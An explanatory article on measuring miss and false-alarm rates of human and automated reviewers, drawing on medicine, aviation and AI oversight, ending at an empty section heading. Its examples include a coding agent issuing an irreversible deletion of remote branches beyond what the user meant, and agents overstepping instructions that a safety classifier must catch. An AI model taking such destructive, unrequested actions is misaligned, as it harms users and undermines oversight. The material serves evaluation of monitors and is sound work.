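# Comparing the error rates of human and automated reviewers in safety-critical work

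## What a reviewer decides and how its mistakes are counted

Work is safety-critical when a failure can hurt people or seriously damage property or the environment. In *The Role of AI in Detecting and Mitigating Human Errors*, Gursel, Madadi and colleagues (2024) count nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and the chemical industry as safety-critical. Much of this work includes a review, in which a person or a program looks at one case at a time and either lets it pass or stops it.

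In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the AI company Anthropic describes a request to its coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on a user's behalf. The user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete some of them. The deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A reviewer has to allow or block such a command before it runs. In the older arrangement the user did this by answering a prompt, but in auto mode it is done by a classifier, a language model instructed to sort actions into those that may run and those that may not.

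A radiologist reading a mammogram makes a yes-or-no judgement: she either recalls the woman or sends her home. An airport screener watching bags on an X-ray belt, a pharmacist checking a dose and a programmer reading a colleague's code change make the same sort of decision. In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) argue that these judgements rest on one general process, whatever the field. If they are right, people who review AI agents can use measures from medicine and aircraft inspection, though they still have to find their own error rates.

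### Counting from one table

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands and 10 of them are dangerous, meaning that a reviewer ought to stop them. Suppose also that somebody has already settled which 10 (the settled answer is the reference verdict, and getting it is a job in itself). A reviewer goes through the lot, with these invented results:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 8 | 99 | 107 |
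| Passed | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The 2 dangerous commands that the reviewer let through are misses, and the 99 harmless commands it stopped are false alarms. Each count means little until one divides it by a total, and different fields have different names for the resulting rates.

| Rate | Calculation | Value | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 2 of 10 dangerous | 20% | false-negative rate |
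| Catch rate | 8 of 10 dangerous | 80% | sensitivity, recall, true-positive rate |
| False-alarm rate | 99 of 990 harmless | 10% | false-positive rate, one minus specificity |
| Precision | 8 of 107 stopped | 7.5% | positive predictive value |
| Base rate | 10 of 1,000 cases | 1% | prevalence, prior probability |

The miss rate and the catch rate use only the dangerous column, and the false-alarm rate uses only the harmless one. Adding more harmless commands of the same difficulty would not change any of the three. Precision uses the top row, which includes both columns, so it falls when dangerous commands are rare. In this example the reviewer wrongly stopped one harmless command in ten, yet more than nine in ten of its stops were wrong. An engineer could report the same results as "10% false positives" by dividing by all harmless commands, or as "93% false positives" by dividing by all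 stops. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, discusses why researchers and clinicians misread these terms. He would keep sensitivity and specificity mostly for describing a test against a reference standard, and he prefers predictive values for actual screening.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the least useful of these measures, though it is the one people use first. The reviewer in the table gets 899 of 1,000 verdicts right, or 89.9%. A reviewer who passes every command without reading it scores 99%, because 990 of the commands are harmless, but misses all 10 dangerous ones. Accuracy also changes with the mix of cases. On a test set with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless commands, the first reviewer would score 85% and the second 50%, without either changing how they work. Swets and colleagues call the overall percentage of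 correct decisions "not a very useful goal", since it ignores the balance between the two kinds of right answer.

A miss rate is also inadequate on its own, because a reviewer who stops everything has a miss rate of zero. According to Swets and colleagues, buyers of cockpit warning systems demanded a high catch rate but did not mention false alarms in their specifications, and manufacturers complied. The US Federal Aviation Administration had by then ordered one shutdown of collision-warning devices on airliners because they distracted pilots and air traffic controllers so badly.

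### The threshold and the ROC curve

Changing how readily a reviewer flags cases lowers one error rate but raises the other, because the evidence is usually ambiguous. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Better Decisions through Science*, show this with invented readings of eye pressure, which runs high in glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. A reading below 10 always means a healthy eye, a reading above 40 always means a diseased one, and anything in between can come from either. A doctor who flags every reading of 10 or more finds virtually every case but also flags a great many healthy people. Flagging only readings of 35 or more catches very few healthy people but misses more than half of the patients. A cutoff of 20 catches 90% of the diseased eyes and flags half of the healthy ones.

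The threshold, or cut, is the level of suspicion at which a reviewer flags a case. Lowering it reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires better evidence or better use of the evidence.

A receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, plots one reviewer's catch rate on the vertical axis against its false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. A reviewer who passes everything is at the bottom left corner, and one who stops everything is at the top right. Deciding by coin toss gives a point on the diagonal between them. The better a reviewer tells dangerous cases from harmless ones, the further the curve bows above that diagonal. The name comes from radar engineers in the Second World War, who used such curves to judge how well their sets separated enemy planes from noise.

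The area under the curve condenses this ability into one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for perfection. It has a plain meaning. Show the reviewer one dangerous case and one harmless case, both drawn at random, and the area is the probability of picking the dangerous one correctly. (Swets and colleagues call the area "accuracy", which is a different thing from the percentage of right answers above.)

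Two reviewers can therefore differ in both error rates and still be equally good at telling the cases apart. Swets and colleagues give an example from mammography. A radiologist who acts on a 5% probability of cancer might catch 80% of cancers with a false-alarm rate of 20%. If the radiologist acted on a 2% probability instead, the detection rate might rise to 95% and the false-alarm rate to 50%. The lower threshold finds 15 more of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 30 more of every 100 women without cancer.

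One can check whether two such points belong together. The commonest model, as *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* describes it, treats suspicion as two bell curves of equal width, one for cases that call for action and one for the rest. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is then

distance = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into its position on a standard bell curve. The strict radiologist comes out at 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and the lenient one at 1.64 − 0 = 1.64. On this model the two have practically the same eye for cancer and differ in how readily they act on it.

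Real tests show the pattern too. Swets and colleagues report another team's ROC analysis of three widely used blood tests for HIV:

| Test | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 17% | 0.97 |
| Second | 8% | 5% | 0.97 |
| Third | 21% | 12% | 0.92 |

The first two tests are equally good at separating infected from uninfected blood, but their manufacturers set different thresholds. The third has higher rates of both kinds of error than the second, so a difference in threshold cannot explain its worse results.

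Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to lean towards blocking, reads each action and passes whatever it flags to a slower stage that reasons step by step. Anthropic reports that the filter alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and stopped 8.5% of ordinary ones, while the two stages together missed 17% and stopped 0.4%. The change partly reflects a raised threshold, but the slower stage also seems to improve discrimination, since the formula above gives a distance of about 2.9 for the filter and 3.6 for the two stages together. This estimate is shaky because the miss rates rest on 52 actions, the false-alarm rates come from a separate set of 10,000, and the result depends heavily on the bell-curve assumption so far out in the tail.

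A person's threshold is harder to see than a machine's because it isn't a setting that can be looked up. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had 121 technicians look for cracks with ultrasound. Each technician answered only yes or no, so each gave a single point on the graph. Swets and colleagues show these points scattered over almost all of the graph's usable region. Some technicians flagged almost none of the sound metal, and others flagged nearly everything. Ability also varied. The average area under the curve ranged from about 0.95 at the best bases to 0.55, barely above guessing, at the worst.

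To separate the two sources of error for any one person, the reviewer has to grade each case rather than answer yes or no. The grades might run in five steps from confidently harmless to confidently dangerous. An analyst can then place the cutoff between each pair of neighbouring steps in turn and trace a curve. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* compares six examiners who assessed salivary gland tumours by ultrasound. Two of them were both worse at telling tumours apart and more inclined to call them malignant, which their false-alarm rates alone would not have revealed.

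### Checking a claim that the machine errs less than people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) makes a claim of this form. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

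The 89% applies only to those commands. Anthropic has published several other miss rates for auto mode, which vary widely with the cases tested. The 17% above came from real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The same pipeline missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside. A later version missed 7% of synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, but Anthropic warns against treating that 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. Anyone who quotes a miss rate for the classifier has to name the case set and the version.

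A reviewer's catch rate also depends on its threshold, or how readily it blocks an action. Each tester met one planted danger, and Anthropic reports no human false-alarm rate alongside the 13.6% catch rate. The testers may have been poor at recognising danger, or so ready to approve that recognition hardly mattered. The second explanation has some support, because users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, and the testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's false-alarm rate on ordinary actions, given earlier as 0.4%, makes it unlikely that it caught more dangers just by blocking indiscriminately.

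The comparison also depends on who the human reviewers were. These testers worked in an environment built for the study, on code that was not theirs, and a bad approval had no consequences for them. They may resemble a tired user clicking through prompts, but they are a poor stand-in for an engineer guarding a production database. Anthropic concedes in its earlier account that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The Air Force results show the same dependence on a larger scale, since a machine with an area of 0.80 would have outperformed the technicians at some bases and done worse than those at others.

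Last comes the price of each mistake. When auto mode wrongly blocks a command, the agent usually finds another way and loses one attempt; a wrongly approved command can wipe out data for good. In aircraft inspection a false alarm grounds a sound plane and a miss may kill its passengers. Swets and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold in such cases, stated as the slope of the ROC curve at the point where the reviewer ought to work:

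best slope = (share of harmless cases ÷ share of dangerous cases) × (stakes in a harmless case ÷ stakes in a dangerous case).

The stakes in a case are the benefit of getting it right plus the loss from getting it wrong. A steeper slope means a stricter threshold. With a base rate of 1% and equal stakes in dangerous and harmless cases, the slope is 99, far above the range of about 1/5 to 5 that Swets and colleagues give for thresholds in practice. If the stakes in a dangerous case are 99 times those in a harmless one, the slope falls to 1 and a moderate threshold is right.

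By the same arithmetic, the choice between two tests can depend on how many of the people tested are infected. The first HIV test catches 3 more of every 100 infected people than the second, but wrongly flags 12 more of every 100 uninfected people. If half of those tested are infected, the first test is better when a miss is more than 4 times as bad as a false alarm, but if only 1 in 100 is infected, a miss has to be more than 396 times as bad.

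## Establishing which cases were really dangerous

In the example of 1,000 commands, the 10 dangerous ones were already known. Real commands and mammograms come without such labels. To label them, an evaluator can plant dangerous cases, wait to see which cases do harm, or ask experts or AI models to judge. Each method mislabels some cases, and a wrong label changes the reviewer's measured error rates.

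### Planting known errors

A seeded case is a dangerous case that the evaluator deliberately places among ordinary ones, so nobody has to argue afterwards about whether the danger was there. For example, Anthropic's research vendor inserted a dangerous command into a permission prompt.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested programs that referee scientific papers by seeding papers with errors. They took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and made one clean copy and three copies with errors of each. Nearly every copy with errors had four, one each in the citations, the numbers, the mathematics and the general text, for a total of 357. An AI model proposed each edit, and a program accepted it only if it passed some mechanical checks and the paper still compiled. In one abstract, 14 dwarf galaxies became 140, although the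 analysis in the body of the paper still covered 14. In another paper, a computing time went from 4 minutes to 6, which no longer fitted the 13-hour baseline and 200-fold speedup in the same sentence.

The twelve reviewing systems caught between 1% and 81% of the errors in a corpus. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, had the highest catch rate on astrophysics, 70.6%, but its lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 9 percentage points to a statistically insignificant 2 when GPT-5.5 worked from a shorter prompt.

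Such catch rates hold only for the kinds of error that were planted. On the machine-learning papers, the more capable systems caught 71% of the typos and other cosmetic slips, but only 45% of a more serious group that included methods sections at odds with the results. Planting more typos would therefore have produced a higher overall catch rate. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, a result or a conclusion, in which the best system caught 27%. Both the systems and the errors differed between the tests, so the gap between 27% and 81% can't be attributed to either alone. Catch rates also depend on the scoring rule, since some of the misses in the 115-paper test were errors that the system had recorded in its working log but left out of the final review.

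Planted errors may also look unlike natural ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports an audit of 50 contradictions that a language model had written into papers. Human raters found that 34% did not follow coherently from the neighbouring sentences and that 8% sounded obviously machine-written. *Beyond Imitation* argues that this clumsiness should make the errors easier to find, so the reviewing systems' poor results still count against them. That seems right for a low catch rate, but a high catch rate on clumsy errors would prove much less. Planting errors also can't measure how often dangerous cases occur naturally, because the evaluator chooses how many to plant.

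Harmless cases need a reference verdict as well. The clean copies in the peer-review benchmark are papers without planted errors, but they may still contain errors that were there originally. Whenever a system flagged something in a clean copy, the researchers needed a further verdict on whether the flaw was real. They report "false-positive rates" below 10% for most systems, but they divide false flags by all flags, so the figure is one minus precision, not the false-alarm rate defined earlier.

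### When all the judges agree

A referee's report is several pages of prose, so someone has to decide whether it mentions the planted error. Zubeldia and colleagues used three AI judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and took the majority verdict. All three agreed in the first round on 93.5% of 4,084 verdicts.

The judges were matching reports against a list of known errors, which is much easier than finding the errors. With the list, the correlation between any two judges' votes was at least 0.90. When a similar panel classified general complaints about the clean copies, for which no list existed, the correlation was only 0.32 to 0.58. The 93.5% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well an AI panel would decide which cases are dangerous in the first place.

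Judges can agree on a wrong answer even when they have a list. One of the researchers checked 132 verdicts for a single astrophysics paper without seeing the panel's decisions, and agreed with the panel on 127. In all five disagreements, the panel had credited a reviewing system with a catch that the researcher rejected, which raised the measured catch rate from 31.1% to 34.8%. One paper and one annotator are weak evidence, but errors that all go in the same direction do not average out in a larger test.

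Agreement among judges is strong evidence only if they make their mistakes independently. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, they are all wrong on 1 case in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but on 100 in 1,000 if they always make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured where current models fall between these extremes. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs with trusted labels. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

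A standard formula turns a panel of k judges, whose errors have an average correlation r, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

For the three models, r was 0.56, so together they are worth about 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues warn that the figure of 1.4 measures how much independent evidence the votes contain and does not predict how often the majority will be right.

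In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine somewhat older models 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were right on 290 items. All nine were wrong on 51, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item, and on 29 of the 51 they all gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% Kohli calculates for nine independent judges of the same ability.

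After Kohli allowed for how much people disagreed about each item, at least two thirds of the shortfall in the majority's accuracy remained, so hard items do not seem to explain all the shared errors. About half of the errors on items that every model got wrong came from answering "contradiction" too readily, which looks like a shared tendency.

Picking judges from different companies does not make their errors independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between models from Google alone. Pairing a leading model with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were wrong far more often. They recommend collecting a small set of trusted verdicts and using it to measure the errors that judges share.

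An AI judge does most damage when it shares a blind spot with the AI reviewer it scores, because it then records the reviewer's miss as a correct pass. Zubeldia and colleagues found no sign that judges favoured systems built on their own company's models, but they note that their test could not detect a bias shared by all three judges.

Human panels have the same weakness, apparently in a milder form. Kohli's reference verdict was the majority answer of 100 people per item, and the same kind of calculation gave those annotators between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the set of items. On some items the 100 people split almost evenly between the three answers, so another 100 might well have produced a different majority. Specialists judging their own field would know more than these annotators, but they can still disagree about what counts as an error. In *Everyone insane or what?*,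 a comment on LWN, a news site for Linux developers, pm215 (2026) called false positives from an automated tool a pure loss. Another reader replied with an example of an AI code reviewer's report that was "correct but impossible *now*", and thought it might justify adding a comment to the code. A panel that hasn't settled such questions in writing beforehand will settle them differently from case to case.

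### Waiting for harm to show

An evaluator can wait to see which cases turn out to be dangerous instead of relying on a panel. Cancer screening programmes do this by counting cancers found between screenings, and programmers do it by using bug reports. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, keep unusually good records of this kind. A developer who repairs a bug can add a "Fixes" tag naming the earlier change that caused it, which identifies that change as a dangerous case that human reviewers let through.

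These bugs are real, but they can take years to find. Pebblebed's *kernel bugs*, a study from an investment fund, matched 125,183 bugs to their fixes and found that a bug stayed hidden for 2.1 years on average. The longest-lived, a buffer overflow in networking code, lasted 20.7 years. A few very old bugs pull the average up. Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* gives a median of 0.7 years and reports that developers found 86.5% of the bugs within five years. These figures cover only bugs that somebody eventually found. A change from last spring with no tag against it may be harmless, or it may contain a bug that nobody has found yet, so an evaluator who counts every untagged change as harmless will count some correct warnings as false alarms.

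The records are also incomplete. LWN calls the tags perhaps the best available proxy for the number of bugs, but an inaccurate one, because developers have to remember to add them and have to name the right change. Tracing a fix back to the change that introduced the bug is also error-prone. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, raised the F1 score of automatic tracing on a widely used kernel dataset from 0.64 to 0.81. F1 is a kind of average of precision and catch rate, and perfect tracing would score 1, so even the better method leaves many wrong or missing links.

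### Bugs that had already passed human review

A well-known comparison of human and AI reviewers also used kernel records. Sashiko is an AI system that reviews patches, or proposed changes, to the kernel. Its documentation, the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, reports that Sashiko, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 53.6% of the bugs in a test based on the last 1,000 changes with fix tags. Paf (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, a comment on LWN, likewise describes the test set as patches that developers merged and later had to fix. The documentation adds that Sashiko is "in some sense" already above the human level, because all of these bugs had made it through human review.

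That last comparison is meaningless. Every bug was in the test set because human reviewers had missed it, so the human miss rate was 100% by construction, however good the reviewers were. Sashiko would also have a 100% miss rate on a test set made of bugs it had missed. Suppose developers submit 1,000 patches with bugs, human reviewers stop 800 of them, and the other 200 are merged and fixed later. An AI reviewer tested on those 200 catches 107. On this test, people catch 0% and the AI catches 53.5%, even though people caught 80% of the original 1,000. The AI's rate over all 1,000 could be anything from 11% to 91%, because nobody ran it on the 800 that people stopped.

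The 53.6% is a useful estimate of the share of human-missed bugs that the AI would catch as an additional reviewer. Selecting bugs that people missed suits that purpose, though the set contains only those that somebody later found. The source of the figure is another reason for caution. In ETN's *Tekoäly tarkistaa nyt Linux-ytimen koodia*, a Finnish trade-press article, the kernel developer Roman Gushchin describes the measurements as his own, and ETN notes that Google developed the tool and pays for the model calls. The model may also have seen some of the fixes in training, since they were public, and the documentation mentions no check for this. Zubeldia and colleagues avoided this problem by using papers newer than the training data of every model they tested.

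The evidence on Sashiko's false alarms is much weaker. The Linux Foundation puts false positives "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and says most fall in a grey zone. Another LWN commenter replied to Paf that a test on known bugs also doesn't measure how developers respond to wrong comments, and that a convincing false report could lead them to introduce new bugs. Paf answered that Sashiko's definite bug reports seemed rarely to be wrong.

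A fairer comparison needs cases chosen without regard to either reviewer's verdict. A project could run the AI on every patch as first submitted, record what human reviewers found in the same patches, and keep every bug that the AI, the reviewers or later users reported. Everyone would still miss some bugs, but the project could estimate how many from the overlap between what the AI and the human reviewers found.

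### The passed cases that nobody reads

Suppose a reviewer screens 100,000 cases and flags 500. Investigators look into all 500 and find that 400 are dangerous, but nobody checks the 99,500 that passed. The records then contain 400 catches and no misses, so the miss rate looks like zero.

Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It arises when the verdict under test affects the chance that someone checks the case. It also inflates the false-alarm rate, which makes the reviewer look worse. Of the 500 cases with a known answer, 100 were harmless, and the reviewer had flagged all of them, so the false-alarm rate appears to be 100%. Across all of the nearly 99,500 harmless cases, it is about 0.1%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same effect in medical tests, where checking only the positive results makes both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate look too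 high. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Investigators can estimate how many dangerous cases a reviewer missed by reading a random sample of the cases it passed. Suppose they read 2,000 and find that 2 are dangerous. That rate of 0.1% implies about 100 misses among all 99,500 passed cases. If the reviewer caught another 400 dangerous cases, there were about 500 in total, and it missed about 20% of them.

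An estimate based on two dangerous cases is very imprecise, however. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 12 to 359 misses, or a miss rate of 3% to 47%. If the investigators had found one dangerous case, the estimated miss rate would have been 11%, and with three it would have been 27%. If they had found none, the data would still have been compatible with about 180 misses and a miss rate of 31%. Where dangerous cases are rare, a reliable estimate requires reading many cases. Reading ten times as many and finding 20 dangerous ones would narrow the range to about 13% to 28%.

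Investigators can save effort by reading mainly the passed cases that looked most suspicious, as long as they record the chance each case had of being selected. If they read 1 in 5 cases from a group, each dangerous case they find there counts as 5 misses, and if they read 1 in 100, it counts as 100. A single dangerous case from a thinly sampled group can therefore dominate the estimate of total misses. Cronin and Vickers (2008) showed how unstable such corrections can be in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. When they varied the number of known misses in one simulated data set from 0 to 4, the corrected area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.550, hardly better than guessing, to 0.852.

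Newer correction methods, such as those in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025), also work from each case's chance of being checked. They assume that the recorded information accounts for who got checked. Doctors often break this assumption for good reasons. A patient with a normal test result who looks ill may get the definitive examination anyway, and if nobody writes down what worried the doctor, the statistician cannot correct for it. Choosing at random which cases to check avoids this problem.

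Sometimes the definitive check is too invasive to give to everyone who tested negative, so researchers use a milder one for some of them. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 of them had the definitive X-ray examination of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on finding no evidence of a clot during a follow-up period. If the milder check misses disease, researchers record some of the test's misses as correct passes. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* says that using a better check for positive results than for negative ones should make both of the test's error rates look lower than they are, while *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* says that the direction of the bias can vary when the two checks give different results.

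Sampling also requires a list of what passed. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, notes that when software sorts a fixed set of documents into relevant and irrelevant, one can count the relevant documents it missed. When a lawyer checks a brief that an AI wrote, however, the brief shows no sign of a precedent that the AI left out. Williams concludes that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents. This is fair for omissions, because finding the total means doing the research again, but it goes too far for invented citations, which one can count and sample across many briefs.

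### Mistakes in the reference verdict

Suppose now that every case has a reference verdict, but the verdict is wrong for 10 of 100 dangerous cases and 10 of 100 harmless ones. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 20% and a true false-alarm rate of 10% stops 80 of the dangerous cases and 10 of the harmless ones.

Of the 100 cases labelled dangerous, 90 really are dangerous and 10 are harmless. If the labelling mistakes are independent of the reviewer's, the reviewer stops 72 of the 90 and 1 of the 10, for a measured miss rate of 27%. Of the 100 cases labelled harmless, the reviewer stops 9 of the 90 that are harmless and 8 of the 10 that are dangerous, for a measured false-alarm rate of 17%. Both measured rates are higher than the reviewer's true rates, which are 20% for misses and 10% for false alarms.

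If the reference verdict is instead wrong only on cases the reviewer also gets wrong, as can happen when an AI judge scores a similar AI, then 10 of the 20 misses count as correct passes and all 10 false alarms count as catches.

| Reference verdict | Measured miss rate | Measured false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 20% | 10% |
| 10% wrong, unrelated to the reviewer's mistakes | 27% | 17% |
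| 10% wrong, only where the reviewer is wrong | 10% | 0% |

When dangerous commands are rare, the measured miss rate is far more sensitive to errors in the reference verdicts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, and the reference verdict is wrong for 1% of the dangerous commands and 1% of the harmless ones, independently of the reviewer. The reference then labels 99 harmless commands as dangerous and 1 dangerous command as harmless. Half of the 198 commands labelled dangerous are actually harmless. The reviewer correctly passes most of those, but each of these passes counts as a miss. The measured miss rate is therefore 55% instead of 20%, while the false-alarm rate stays at 10%.

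In this situation, carefully rechecking the 198 commands takes little effort and repairs nearly all of the damage, but the recheck has to cover all of them. Evaluators often re-read only the cases where the reviewer and the reference verdict disagree. Every correction then turns a disagreement into an agreement, so the reviewer's figures can only improve, and any mistakes the two share stay in the data.

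## Measuring each reviewer under working conditions

Even with sound reference verdicts, an evaluator can get the error rates wrong by testing reviewers under conditions that differ from their normal work. A radiologist may do better or worse on a set of test mammograms than she does in the clinic, a difference that radiologists call the laboratory effect. Reviewers in a test may take more care than usual because they know their answers will be marked, or less because their mistakes can't hurt anyone.

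A test of human reviewers should copy the workload, the interruptions and the time available for each case. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools about times when they had accepted output without checking it properly. The users mentioned deadlines, low stakes and a run of good results, and one described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. A test with one task at a time, no deadline and no distractions removes most of the conditions under which these users said they stopped checking.

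Reviewers also shouldn't know which mistake a test measures, since anyone who knows it concerns dangerous commands will look for them. For this reason, the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Tests tend to contain far more dangerous cases than real work does, which can keep reviewers more alert than they would be on the job.

### Programmers checking an agent's code

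After the interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent on six short tasks each. The agent produced correct code for two of the tasks. For another two, its code failed the automatic checks and came with a comment explaining why. For the remaining two, its code had a silent defect: it passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Before handing in the code, participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

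One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, so the miss rate was 61%. They recognised four more but failed to repair them. If a reviewer only has to stop bad code, those four count as caught and the miss rate is 55%.

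Most of the misses came from people who did check. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory check. In 23 cases they ran only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of these checks produced evidence of the defect. Participants looked at that evidence but failed to recognise it in 5 of the 35. An evaluator who counted only whether people checked would have recorded a success rate of 92%.

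An evaluator also could not have relied on the participants' confidence, which they rated at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place. The time they spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, but a test that allows ten minutes for a case that reviewers would spend five minutes on at work will probably overstate the catch rate.

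The study also suggests how much knowing the purpose of a test affects people's performance. After three tasks, the researchers showed each participant how their solutions had done, then set three more. The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% (10 of 36) to 51% (18 of 35). Practice may explain part of this, but one participant said the results had suggested "a trap in the questions" and led to more thorough checking. The first-round figure is therefore the better estimate for an unsuspecting programmer.

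The order of the cases may matter too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If the result holds, an evaluator who places dangerous cases close together will partly measure how alert the previous case made the reviewer.

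Other features of the laboratory could have affected participants' effort in opposite ways. Participants wore glasses that recorded their gaze and a watch that recorded their pulse, which would remind most people that someone was observing them. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem worth as much effort as serious work.

The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Advanced programmers fixed 57%, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although the study had only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

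With only two silent defects per person, the study can't show which individuals were good reviewers. The published counts imply that, of the 35 people with two usable results, 6 fixed both defects, 16 fixed one and 13 fixed neither. If all 35 had had the same 39% chance of fixing each defect, the expected counts would be about 5, 17 and 13. Telling a good reviewer from a lucky one requires many more cases per person.

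### Checking the answers of a web-browsing agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows a log of its steps with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

The first study came closest to ordinary use, because participants ran three tasks at once. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the saving from an aquarium membership. These figures combine the agent's mistakes with the participants' failure to correct them, so they are not miss rates. Six of the aquarium attempts provide something closer to a miss rate, because in those the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three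 of the six participants noticed, and none of those three then found the right answer.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They misjudged 61% of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, 48% when they had a short text with links to the evidence, and 35% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between the three summaries, which may explain some of the gap.

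For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions and compared it with the ordinary log. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. They were right 72.9% of the time with the log and 77.1% with the new interface. The published averages imply that this small gain came entirely from fewer false alarms, with participants rejecting 2 of 24 correct answers with the log and none with the new interface, and that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either one, a miss rate of 46%. Their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted was higher with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the log.

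The figure for everyday use is probably even higher than 46%. Participants could search the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. Several told Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues that they would not put in that much effort in daily life.

### Tests hidden in ordinary work

An evaluator can avoid many of these problems by slipping seeded cases into a reviewer's normal work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the United States. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the live X-ray images that airport screeners watch, and measures how often the screeners spot them under their usual queue, noise and time pressure.

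Clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside samples from patients, or face sanctions. Although the laboratories aren't told the correct results, they may still recognise which samples are tests. If they handle those samples with special care, their scores will be better than their routine work. Pistillo and colleagues think seeded tests in general plausibly overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

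Hidden tests also take a long time to measure one person's error rate reliably. If a screener misses 20% of weapons, an evaluator needs about 60 seeded images to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. At one image per working day, this takes about three months. Inserting more images per day would shorten the test, but it would also make weapons seem more common and keep the screener unusually alert.

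AI companies have people who read what their automated monitors flag, and these reviewers could take the same kind of test. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published example of this.

### Three test sets for one classifier

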